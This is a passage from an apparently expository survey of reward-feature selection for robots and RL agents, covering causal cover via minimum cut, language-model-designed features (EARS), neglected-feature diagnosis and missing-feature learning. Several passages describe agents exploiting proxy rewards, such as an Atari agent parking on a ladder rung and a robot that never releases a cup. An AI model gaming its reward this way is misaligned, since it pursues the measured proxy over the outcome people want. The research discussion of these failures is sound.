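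Xu and colleagues use the learned program only as a potential for reward shaping, alongside a separate signal for success or failure. Ordinary shaping gives almost the same total reward to a robot that drops an object at the last moment as to one that never picked it up, so they add milestones that preserve credit for partial progress. They prove that the modified shaping does not change which behaviour is best, so a badly chosen feature can slow learning but cannot change what a fully trained robot does. For the same reason, a well-chosen feature cannot correct the success signal, and if that signal records only whether the cup arrived, the best route still passes over the laptop.

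## Deriving features from a description of the task

If something never varied in the demonstrations, they cannot reveal its importance, but a person can often state it. For example, someone who has never seen the coffee robot move can still ask it to keep the cup away from electronics. Two methods from 2026 start from such statements and choose the features before there is any behaviour to look at. Shi and Knox's framework is a procedure for people to follow, while the other method uses language models for most of the work.

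### From objectives to measurable outcomes

Shi and Knox begin with a list of everything a person wants from the task and ask why each item matters. They ask the same about any further objectives the answers suggest, until they reach the things the person wants for their own sake, called fundamental objectives. In their driving example, avoiding traffic and construction saves time, while avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes saves money. "Drive safely" becomes fewer collisions, and "drive smoothly" becomes less passenger discomfort.

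The approach comes from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who argued in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people should decide what they value before looking at their options. Asking why can also widen a list of objectives. If the coffee robot's designer writes "keep away from the laptop" and then asks why, the answer is to avoid ruining belongings with spilled coffee. That objective also protects a phone or a passport.

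It doesn't guarantee a complete list, though. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that companies often consider too few criteria when they choose between strategies. It can also be hard to know when to stop asking. According to a summary of Keeney's 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision may be a means in another. Saving time may be fundamental for a route planner, but the passenger may want to save time only so they can catch a train.

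A reward can't include "less passenger discomfort" until someone decides how to measure it. Shi and Knox therefore give each fundamental objective one or more outcome variables, which are measurable stand-ins. They measure time by trip duration in seconds, discomfort by a satisfaction rating, and collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Some stand-ins are better than others. Peak acceleration, for example, would register both a crash and an emergency stop that prevented one.

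Shi and Knox suggest splitting an objective into more concrete parts if it has no measurable stand-in, and using several variables if an agent could exploit a single one. If a variable can't be observed during training, they suggest measuring its causes instead. Their method for shortening the list of variables also relies on replacing variables with their causes.

### The cheapest set of causes

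The outcome variables form a candidate set, which is usually longer than the designer wants. Each variable has a cost, such as the effort of measuring it, and some of them seem redundant because others cause them. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. A selection of variables covers a given variable in either of two cases:

- The selection contains that variable.
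- The variable has causes in the graph, and the selection covers every one of them.

The reasoning is that the causes determine the effect, so a reward that includes all the causes doesn't need a separate term for the effect.

In an invented example with four variables, speed costs 1 to measure and following distance costs 2. Both affect hard braking, which costs 4 to measure. Hard braking causes passenger discomfort, which costs 10 to measure because somebody has to ask the passengers. The reward has to account for discomfort.

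| Selection | Cost | Does it cover discomfort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger discomfort | 10 | Yes, directly |
| Hard braking | 4 | Yes, because it is the only listed cause of discomfort |
| Speed and following distance | 3 | Yes, because together they cover hard braking |
| Speed | 1 | No, because following distance is uncovered |

The cheapest cover is speed plus following distance, at a cost of 3.

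Checking every selection is easy with four variables, but 30 variables have more than a billion selections. Shi and Knox avoid this search by proving that a selection is a valid cover exactly when it includes at least one variable on every path from a root cause (a variable with no causes in the graph) to a variable the reward must account for. If a path contains no selected variable, its root cause is uncovered. The next variable then has an uncovered cause, so it is uncovered too, and the same reasoning applies to each later variable on the path, including the one the reward must account for.

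The task is now to block every path at the lowest total cost, which is called a minimum cut problem. Each variable is like a water pipe whose capacity equals its cost. Water enters at the root causes, flows along the arrows without further restriction, and leaves at passenger discomfort. Ford and Fulkerson's 1956 theorem implies that the lowest-cost set of pipes that stops the water has a total capacity equal to the largest possible flow. In the example, 1 unit can flow through speed and 2 through following distance, and hard braking and discomfort can each carry all 3. The largest flow is therefore 3, so no cover costs less than 3. If hard braking cost 2 instead of 4, it would be the bottleneck, and the algorithm would select it alone.

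Standard algorithms solve this quickly even for large graphs. Shi and Knox offer a rougher method for designers who don't know all the costs or causes. The designer starts with the variables that matter most and replaces expensive ones with cheaper causes until the total fits a budget.

### When a cause replaces its effect

A minimum cut gives the lowest-weight cover of a graph, but the graph may be wrong. Suppose swerving also causes discomfort, but nobody included it. The reward would then have terms only for speed and following distance, and the car could swerve without penalty. If the designer adds swerving with a weight of 3, the minimum total weight rises to 6. If the designer also adds cabin temperature with a weight of 2 and rough roads with a weight of 3, covering all the causes has a total weight of 11, so the minimum cut is to measure discomfort itself, which has a weight of 10.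 An incomplete graph therefore makes indirect features look better than they are. Measuring discomfort directly also captures the effects of causes that nobody has thought of.

The graph must not contain loops, but removing them can make the reward worse. In Shi and Knox's example, trip time and collisions affect each other. They keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and delete the reverse one, because trip time can be measured first. If the graph had only those two variables, trip time would then cover collisions, and the algorithm would leave collisions out of the reward even if they were easy to measure. A realistic graph would include other causes of collisions, but the designer would have to think of them.

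Even a complete graph may not be enough if the reward is a weighted sum. Speed determines trip time and contributes to hard braking, so a selection that includes speed covers trip time without an extra feature. But a single weight on speed can't favour a moderate speed, as with the mini-golf shots, whereas separate terms for trip time and discomfort could. Following distance has a similar problem, because a ten-metre gap is ample at walking pace but dangerous on a motorway.

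A more basic objection is that rewarding causes gives the agent credit for means instead of ends. Decision analysts already warn against scoring the two together. One example, from the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, is pipeline accidents. Preventing them matters because they affect outcomes such as loss of life and environmental damage, so scoring accidents as well would count the same harm twice. Causal cover reduces double counting by dropping the effect, but this can leave a reward that contains only means. Shi and Knox criticise reward shaping for building in people's ideas about how to do a task. They expect their framework to reduce reward hacking because its terms come from objectives instead of intermediate behaviours, but the cover step can bring those behaviours back.

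Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do in a world with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of succeeding. If the agent succeeds, it moves to a middle state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward once and sends the agent back to the common state.

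Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step and the goal gives a reward of 20. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible. Suppose the designer then gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because it is on the way to the goal. Moving on earns about 0.21 per step under this proxy, but staying in the middle earns 1, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the middle state has the same effect.

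Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value, where a state's value reflects the rewards likely to follow it. They prove that even slight conflation leads to the worst outcome in this world if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. They expect the same problem in other environments where the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often, but can repeatedly visit states that lead towards them and are worth much less than average in themselves.

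One example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, while the agent kept receiving the learned reward for being nearly there.

Passenger discomfort doesn't fit this pattern well, because it builds up throughout the trip. Replacing it with speed and following distance is more likely to distort the car's trade-offs than to keep it from finishing the trip. Coffee delivery fits much better. Suppose checking whether the person has received the cup is difficult, and the graph lists two causes of a delivery: the cup is in the robot's hand, and the hand is near the person. If the robot is rewarded for both causes every second, it would earn the most by standing beside the person and never letting go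 of the cup. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to wait, but the reward would then need a separate term for the delivery, which requires the check the designer was trying to avoid.

Learning the weights from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because people choose some things only as a means to others. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she is only thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

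They also analyse the usual method of learning rewards from comparisons, which assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. If people compare single steps and also consider where those steps lead, then with unlimited data the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. Similarly, a person comparing speeds and following distances will answer according to the comfort they expect, so the weights will include their beliefs about what makes a ride comfortable.

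### Fitting weights with hypothetical questions

In the final step, Shi and Knox find the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of behaviours. The behaviours are hypothetical and consist only of feature totals, so the method can construct whichever comparison would be most useful. It chooses each comparison to split the region of still-possible weights near its centre, so that either answer rules out a large part of the region.

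With two features, this is close to repeatedly halving a range. Suppose one second near the laptop is as bad as somewhere between 0 and 16 seconds of travel. The first question is whether the person would rather have the cup near the laptop for one second or wait eight seconds longer for it. Someone for whom the true figure is five lets the cup pass near the laptop, which leaves a range of 0 to 8. Questions about four seconds and then six narrow the range to between 4 and 6.

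For n features, the number of questions grows in proportion to

n log(nR/ε)

where R is the size of the initial region and ε is the acceptable error. Greater precision is therefore cheap. With a fixed number of features, making the acceptable error ten times smaller always adds about the same number of questions.

Shi and Knox emphasise that the answers cannot contradict one another, because the method only asks questions that earlier answers have left open. But consistent answers can still be wrong. If the person mistakenly chooses the longer wait in the first question, the range becomes 8 to 16, which excludes the true value of five, and no later answer can correct this. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the first answer as a possible mistake.

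Shi and Knox ran no experiments, either to train an agent on a reward built this way or to have people try the procedure. They proved that the algorithm finds the minimum-weight cover and took the limits on the number of questions from earlier work on optimisation. Whether people can draw an adequate causal graph, or would agree with the resulting reward, remains untested.

### Two language models agree on a list

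*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents the second method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), and reports experiments with it. EARS is "experience-free" because it produces a reward without running an agent in the environment, which is useful where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

EARS begins with a conversation between two copies of the language model Gemini 3 Pro. One plays a stakeholder (somebody affected by the agent's decisions) and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and the code that defines what the agent can observe. A fixed series of prompts leads them to list the objectives people might have, discard those that can't be measured from the observations, and write a Python function for each of the rest. These functions are the reward features.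 For a pandemic policy, they might measure the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of current restrictions and hospital capacity.

The language model also estimates the range of each feature's total over an episode. If the strictness of restrictions runs from 0 to 4 and an episode has 192 steps, the total can be from 0 to 768. EARS then creates imagined trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. Many of these trajectories could never happen, such as a long, strict lockdown in which nearly everyone is critically ill. They can still provide information about the weights, because a weighted sum assigns a return to any combination of totals.

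*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) also described learning from "what if?" questions, but its method needs a model, trained on earlier data, of how the environment changes, while EARS needs only the features and their ranges.

The two trajectories in each question differ in at most two features, on the assumption that this makes them easier to compare. EARS generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer is most uncertain. Suppose each second of travel has a weight of −1, and earlier answers have narrowed the weight on each second near the laptop to between −50 and −3. Comparing one second near the laptop with ten extra seconds of travel is useful, because the second near the laptop could be better by 7 or worse by 40. If the alternative is only two extra seconds of travel, the longer trip is better under every remaining weight, so the answer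 would add no information.

That version assumes the answers contain no mistakes. For noisy answers, EARS trains ten small neural networks and selects the pair on which their predictions differ most for comparison. It then fits a weighted sum using the Bradley–Terry model.

### Results against directly prompted rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, with two ground-truth rewards for each simulation. They compared it with asking a language model to write the whole reward function at once. Such methods usually revise the code after training an agent, but they skipped this step because it requires running the environment.

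The score was the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated episodes agrees with the ground truth's. In the results below, both methods received a detailed description of the ground-truth reward, including its trade-offs. A language model used that description to answer EARS's preference queries. The scores are averages over three runs.

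| Ground-truth reward | Directly prompted reward | EARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic, including political cost | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, medical risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, financial cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed, spacing and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did clearly better on the pandemic reward with political cost and on the medical-risk reward. The other four differences were small compared with the variation between runs. EARS did slightly worse on the average-speed reward, which is simple enough to specify completely in one sentence, and neither method did well on the other traffic reward.

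Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested less precise descriptions, like those a careful person might write. EARS again did much better than the other method on medical risk, scoring 0.85 against 0.27, but did worse on the traffic reward for speed, spacing and smoothness, scoring −0.03 against 0.27. On the other traffic reward, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.95 and 0.94.

Giving the language model more detail did little to improve some of the directly prompted rewards. On medical risk, they scored 0.16 with no description of the objectives, 0.27 with a less precise description and 0.21 with a detailed one, differences well within the variation between runs. Comparing two outcomes at a time may be easier for a language model than choosing all the weights at once. But no experiment kept the directly prompted reward's features and relearned only the weights, so it isn't clear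 how much of EARS's advantage comes from better features.

Another experiment shows that EARS depends heavily on its features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation and used the raw observations as features, including all 312 in the pandemic simulation. The scores on the two pandemic rewards fell from 0.73 and 0.94 to −0.42 and −0.05, and those on the two glucose rewards from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The researchers suggest that the questions focused on irrelevant variables because the method targets differences between the possible rewards, which are largest for variables whose weights are still unknown.

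A high score means that EARS reproduced the ground-truth reward, which may itself be flawed. Two of the ground-truth rewards, average speed and the pandemic reward without political cost, are among the flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues studied, so a perfect score on either would mean that EARS had reproduced its flaw.

### Where the preferences came from

For the results in the table, a language model answered the preference queries. Each answer was the majority vote of three responses, so 1,000 preferences would take 3,000 calls. In the experiment with raw observations and several others, the answers came from the ground-truth reward, so no human answered any of the queries. Using the ground-truth reward was technically difficult because it is computed from real steps in the simulation, while an imagined trajectory is only a list of totals.

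Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues solved this by fitting a second model to predict the ground truth's ranking of real episodes from their feature totals, and using it to label the imagined trajectories. But they fitted it on the same 500 episodes they later used to score EARS, so information from the test influenced the training labels. These scores are best read as showing what the features could achieve with a labeller already fitted to the test episodes. The results with a language model as labeller don't have this problem.

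Even with this help, EARS did not always outperform the directly prompted rewards. Using 2,000 noisy preferences from the fitted labeller, it scored 0.71 on the financial-cost reward, while the directly prompted rewards scored 0.79 with the less precise description and 0.84 with the detailed one. For average speed, EARS scored 0.90, while the directly prompted rewards scored 0.94 and 1.00, respectively.

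On the pandemic reward with political cost, EARS scored 0.73 with the fitted labeller but only 0.32 when a language model answered from the detailed description. An unknown part of that gap comes from the test episodes. The rest suggests that the features could have supported a better reward if the language model's answers had been better. On the two glucose rewards, the language model's answers led to higher scores, perhaps because the fitted labeller's answers included deliberate random errors.

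The fitted labeller also affects a comparison with methods that learn from real episodes. EARS needed far fewer preferences than one of these methods and usually matched or beat the other. But both methods learned from raw observations, without the features the language models designed. The weaker one also fed every step of an episode into a small neural network. A glucose episode has 96 variables at each of 5,760 steps, or more than half a million inputs. The comparison is therefore better evidence for using a short list of features than for using imagined trajectories.

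Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any agents on the learned rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation and they mainly wanted to know whether the rewards ranked behaviour correctly. The 500 test episodes came from agents at various stages of training on the ground-truth reward. As with the Mirage reward, a learned reward that scores well on these episodes may still misrank behaviour that none of those agents tried.

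They suggest a study with human stakeholders as a natural next step, partly because it is unclear whether people can make sensible judgements about impossible trajectories. Such a study could also test what happens when a description leaves out something important. These experiments could not, because a language model wrote the descriptions using the ground-truth reward or a summary of it. Even the less precise description of the first pandemic reward includes a warning against tightening restrictions when infections are low. A real official might forget to mention that, and the experiments don't show whether it would come up in the conversation between the two language models.

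## Irrelevant, underspecified and missing features

A candidate set can include features that nobody cares about and omit one that matters. A relevant feature can also get the wrong weight if the data don't show how much people care about it. These three problems need different remedies.

| Feature | In the candidate set? | Do people care about it? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant | Yes | No | Set its weight to zero |
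| Underspecified | Yes | Yes | Collect data that settle its weight |
| Missing | No | Yes | Add it to the candidate set |

### Why indifference looks like inattention

Suppose a person guides the coffee robot's arm across the table ten times. The cup stays upright every time, but it passes the laptop at distances from 5 to 60 centimetres. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care a lot but be too busy keeping the cup level to watch where it is going. Learning methods usually take this kind of inconsistency as evidence that the feature has a low weight.

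Merker, Walker and Bobu set out the problem formally in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026. They extend the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations by giving each feature its own rationality parameter β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(τ) + …)

The weight w₂ is how much the person cares about the second feature, and β₂ is how reliably their demonstrations reflect it. Only their product affects the probability. If β₂ is zero, the product is zero for any w₂, so the demonstrations contain no information about w₂.

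Among the four routes across the table, a demonstrator with weights of −1 for travel time and −5 for time near the laptop, who attends to both, takes route B on 93.5% of trips. If the same person does not attend to the laptop, they take route A on 70.5% of trips, C on 25.9%, B on 3.5% and D on 0.1%. Someone who attends to everything but doesn't care about the laptop chooses the routes in exactly the same proportions, so observing a million more trips would not help distinguish the two people. Partial inattention causes a milder version of the problem, since a laptop weight of −5 with half the attention leads to the same behaviour as a weight of −2.5 with full attention.

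### Finding neglected features by their variance

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, looks for features the person may have neglected and then requests new demonstrations. It assumes that a quantity people control carefully should vary little between demonstrations.

The threshold for "little" variance differs between features, so the method needs a standard of comparison for each one. For every possible combination of features, Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who attends only to that combination. Each demonstrator produces 20 trajectories. The program repeatedly draws ten of these and calculates the variance of each feature. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who don't.

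The robot then compares hypotheses about which features the person neglected. Suppose the features are laptop distance and cup height. The observed variance in laptop distance has a probability of 0.1 if the person attended to it and 0.6 if they didn't. For cup height, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, the results are as follows:

| What the person neglected | Probability of both variances | Probability of the hypothesis |
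| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 12% |
| Laptop distance | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 71% |
| Cup height | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features vary independently, but they often don't. For example, a path that swings away from the laptop may swing towards a person. The number of hypotheses also doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight.

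Irrelevant features also vary widely, so a robot that relied on variance alone would ask about apples and forks. To prevent this, the language model GPT-5.2 reads a description of the task and judges each feature separately. It is instructed to call a feature relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome. Separating irrelevant from underspecified features therefore depends on the language model's common sense, not on the demonstrations. This works for typical concerns, but if somebody has arranged the fruit for a still life and wants nothing to touch it, the model will probably filter out the feature they care about.

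The variance test is also badly suited to finding poor coverage in the demonstrations, which Merker and colleagues list among the causes of underspecification. If every demonstrated route happens to stay far from the laptop, time near the laptop is always zero, and the lack of variance looks like perfect control.

After the diagnosis, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. It then relearns the weights from all the demonstrations, using a different set of β values for each batch. In the original batch, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the others, and in the new batch this is reversed. Each batch therefore counts mainly as evidence about the features the person was concentrating on.

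The method requests demonstrations that focus on a feature without first checking whether the feature matters to the person. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop may still steer around it when told to focus on it, so Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version should ask whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

### What happened when the robot asked

A simulated robot arm carried coffee across a table, with four features that mattered: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. Requests based on the diagnosis led to better rewards than requests about randomly chosen features, even when the candidate set also included four irrelevant objects. The size of the advantage varied between features.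 When the demonstrator ignored height, the reward was already good before any requests, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to keep the cup low anyway.

The test conditions favoured the diagnosis because the simulated demonstrators, like those used to produce the reference distributions, either attended strongly to a feature or ignored it completely. Real people's attention probably falls somewhere in between and changes during a single trip.

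Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. All participants knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. They gave new demonstrations in three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for them. In another, it first showed the path it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

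Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, by 0.021 on a scale where the gap between the best and worst test trajectories is 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its path. Participants who watched the path often misjudged which feature was the problem.

The gain is small, and better demonstrations don't explain most of it. When the robot gave all the features equal attention values, the demonstrations from the third condition lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When it applied the special β values in all three conditions, their differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature helped mainly because the robot could then assume the person was concentrating on that feature.

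But when people focused on the distance to a person, their average distance from the laptop varied about 3.4 times as much between participants as it did without guidance. The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some participants moved closer to it to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as they could. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it. Another five preferred to see the robot's path, which gave them something concrete to correct.

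### Asking for comparisons instead

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature the first time may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), by the same three researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with preference queries, so the robot produces the behaviour and the person only has to choose.

Careless demonstrations can make the robot confident in a wrong estimate of the reward. After ten trips that ignored the laptop, it may be almost certain that a second near the laptop matters less than half a second of travel. Asking whether a five-second detour around the laptop is worthwhile then seems uninformative, because the robot already predicts the answer with high confidence. A standard method wastes its early questions on correcting this false confidence.

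The new method corrects the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. It summarises what the demonstrations suggest about the weights as a Gaussian distribution, then edits each part to form what the researchers call an informed prior:

- For a well-demonstrated feature, it keeps the estimate and the uncertainty.
- For an underspecified feature, it discards the estimate and treats all permitted weights as equally plausible.
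- For an irrelevant feature, it assumes a weight near zero. GPT-5.2 judges each feature ten times, and the assumption is firmer the more often it calls the feature irrelevant.

The robot then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. Nearly all of that uncertainty now concerns the underspecified features, so the questions focus on them automatically. The robot can also name these features and ask the person to compare the two behaviours on them alone.

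Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior on the coffee task and on a task in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Its largest advantage was 30.8% after four questions on the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests most of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates for the underspecified ones.

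A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. If the robot flags a feature that the person demonstrated well, it discards a good estimate and has to ask questions to recover it.

In simulation, telling the person what to focus on had mixed effects. When one feature was underspecified, the reward improved quickly and then declined. The answers gave a lot of information about the laptop feature but none about how to balance it against the other features. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others shrank.

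The benefit was clearer with real people than with simulated respondents. In a study, 12 participants each answered ten questions about each of two neglected features, with and without the informed prior and with and without a named feature. Using the informed prior and naming the feature both significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and the two worked best together. Naming the feature may have helped people even with the standard prior because they can't weigh eight features at once as easily as simulated respondents can.

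Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants didn't clearly prefer having the feature named. One was unsure how much to prioritize it over the others, a balancing problem that also appeared in the simulation. These participants reported far less physical demand than those who had guided the robot arm in the May study (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

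Neither study tested the variance diagnosis on people. In both, the underspecified feature was always known in advance, and in the October study a program had supplied the original demonstrations. Asking about the right feature has helped so far, but the evidence that a robot can find that feature comes from simulated demonstrators.

The researchers also ran some of the learned behaviours on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had not accounted for a cat on the counter, the standard method still brought the knife too close to it after ten questions, while the informed prior kept the knife away. The stove feature had a different flaw. It measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well. Questions about the feature's weight could not correct how it measured distance.

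### Noticing that something is missing

All of this requires the neglected feature to be in the candidate set. If it isn't, the robot can't calculate a variance for it or ask about its weight. The robot can still detect that the features it has don't explain the person's behavior.

Suppose the coffee robot's only reward features are travel time and time near the laptop, and a person demonstrates a new route, E. Route E takes 10 seconds, including half a second near the laptop, because the person is steering the cup around a child. No pair of weights, positive or negative, makes E the best of the five routes. A demonstrator choosing at random would pick E with a probability of 20%, and the best possible weights raise that only to about 22%. By contrast, suitable weights can make route B almost certain.

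In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) measured how confident a robot should be that its features can explain a person's behaviour. They fixed the overall size of the feature weights and used a single β, shared by all features, to represent how closely the behaviour follows the reward those weights define. The robot estimates the weights and β together. β is high for weights that explain the demonstration well. If no weights do, β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

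In one example, the robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance to a laptop. It inferred the right weights with the highest confidence from a perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, and the same weights with somewhat less confidence from a real person's clumsier demonstration. When the demonstration was about keeping away from a person, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread over all the possible weights at the lowest confidence level.

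People also correct robots by pushing them, and this calls for a faster test. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already developed one, based on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, they probably wanted something else. In its simplest form, the estimate is

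β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of directions in which the person can push. In two dimensions, suppose height is the only known feature. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways gives β = 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. The robot adjusts its weights almost fully after the first push and hardly at all after the second.

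Twelve people tried the confidence test on a real robot arm that was carrying a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had no feature for the problem, the test significantly reduced its errors compared with a robot that learned from every push, but it made no difference when the robot had the feature. Participants noticed that the robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it, but they didn't find it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This is expected, since the test only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't teach it what they wanted.

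Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also misclassify a missing feature as ordinary clumsiness if the known features explain the person's behaviour fairly well. This becomes more likely as the candidate set grows, because some combination of features will fit almost any single demonstration. Adding irrelevant features as a precaution can therefore hide the absence of an important one. The gap would become apparent only with many varied demonstrations that no single set of weights can explain together.

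### Teaching the robot a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* added the next step, in which a robot with low confidence asks the person to teach it the missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) expanded the method and tested it further in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*.

The person teaches the feature through feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, they hold the robot's hand directly above it and move the hand away until the distance feels comfortable. For most features, they only have to make sure the feature keeps decreasing along the way, without assigning it numbers. If a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range, they can give that point's position in the range as a percentage.

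One trace supplies a lot of data, because every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. The traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length contains 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns to predict the order of each pair, using the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of returns. Unless the person has given percentages, it also learns to give all the starting points the same high value and all the end points the same low one. The robot then adds the new feature to the candidate set with a weight of zero and adjusts that weight using the push it couldn't explain before.

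An expert taught the robot six features in this way. Four traces were enough for simple ones, such as height above the table. The hardest feature penalised the hand for being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, for passing between them. Even with more traces, the network learned only the general shape of this feature. The method also still relied on the researchers to choose whether each network received positions or orientations, because networks given both learned coincidences in the data.

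Twelve less experienced users taught three features by dragging a simulated robot arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out a study with the real robot. On average, their features were less accurate than the expert's, but the difference was not significant. They were much more accurate than untrained networks.

Bobu and colleagues compared their method, in which people teach the robot missing features separately, with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. When only one feature was missing, their method produced a more accurate reward, even when novices had taught the feature. When the robot started with no features, the method still did better on rewards with two or three features if an expert had taught those features, but it had no reliable advantage when novices had. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because the network learned from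 an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, but the results also suggest that errors in several taught features add up.

Everyone in the study knew which feature to teach and had seen a description of it, but in practice a person who pushes a robot away may only sense that something is wrong. It also isn't obvious what movement would demonstrate a feature as abstract as comfort.

### Having a language model supply the feature

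Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, handed this job to a language model. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot learns weights for its current features from the demonstrations and works out the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
2. GPT-4o receives this trajectory, a demonstrated one, a description of the scene and a list of the known features. It names one further feature that could explain why the demonstration is better.
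3. GPT-4o writes code to calculate that feature.
4. The robot relearns its weights with the new feature included. If its behaviour still differs too much from the demonstration, it returns to the second step.

For the coffee robot with no laptop feature, the pair would be the person's route B and the robot's route A. Comparing them narrows the search to the laptop, which distinguishes the two routes. A language model given only the task description might list everything on the table.

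Peng and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds and a simulated robot arm. The scores below are from tests in which the relevant object had moved since the demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory and 0 means the worst. In two of the alternatives, the language model proposed all the features at once without being given a comparison. One of these learned the weights from demonstrations, while the other had the language model choose them.

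| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once, learned weights | All features at once, proposed weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stove (grid world) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table (arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Tilt of cup (arm) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
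| Person (arm) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop but none for the person. The differences for height and tilt are hard to judge because each score comes from only three runs. The language model's unaided lists tended to include many irrelevant features, which supports the case for short candidate sets. The gap grew when Peng and colleagues moved to a real four-legged robot in a cluttered room, with tasks such as watering a plant and carrying a wet rag past a textbook. There, the unaided language model wrote rewards that depended on the robot's position relative to every object in sight.

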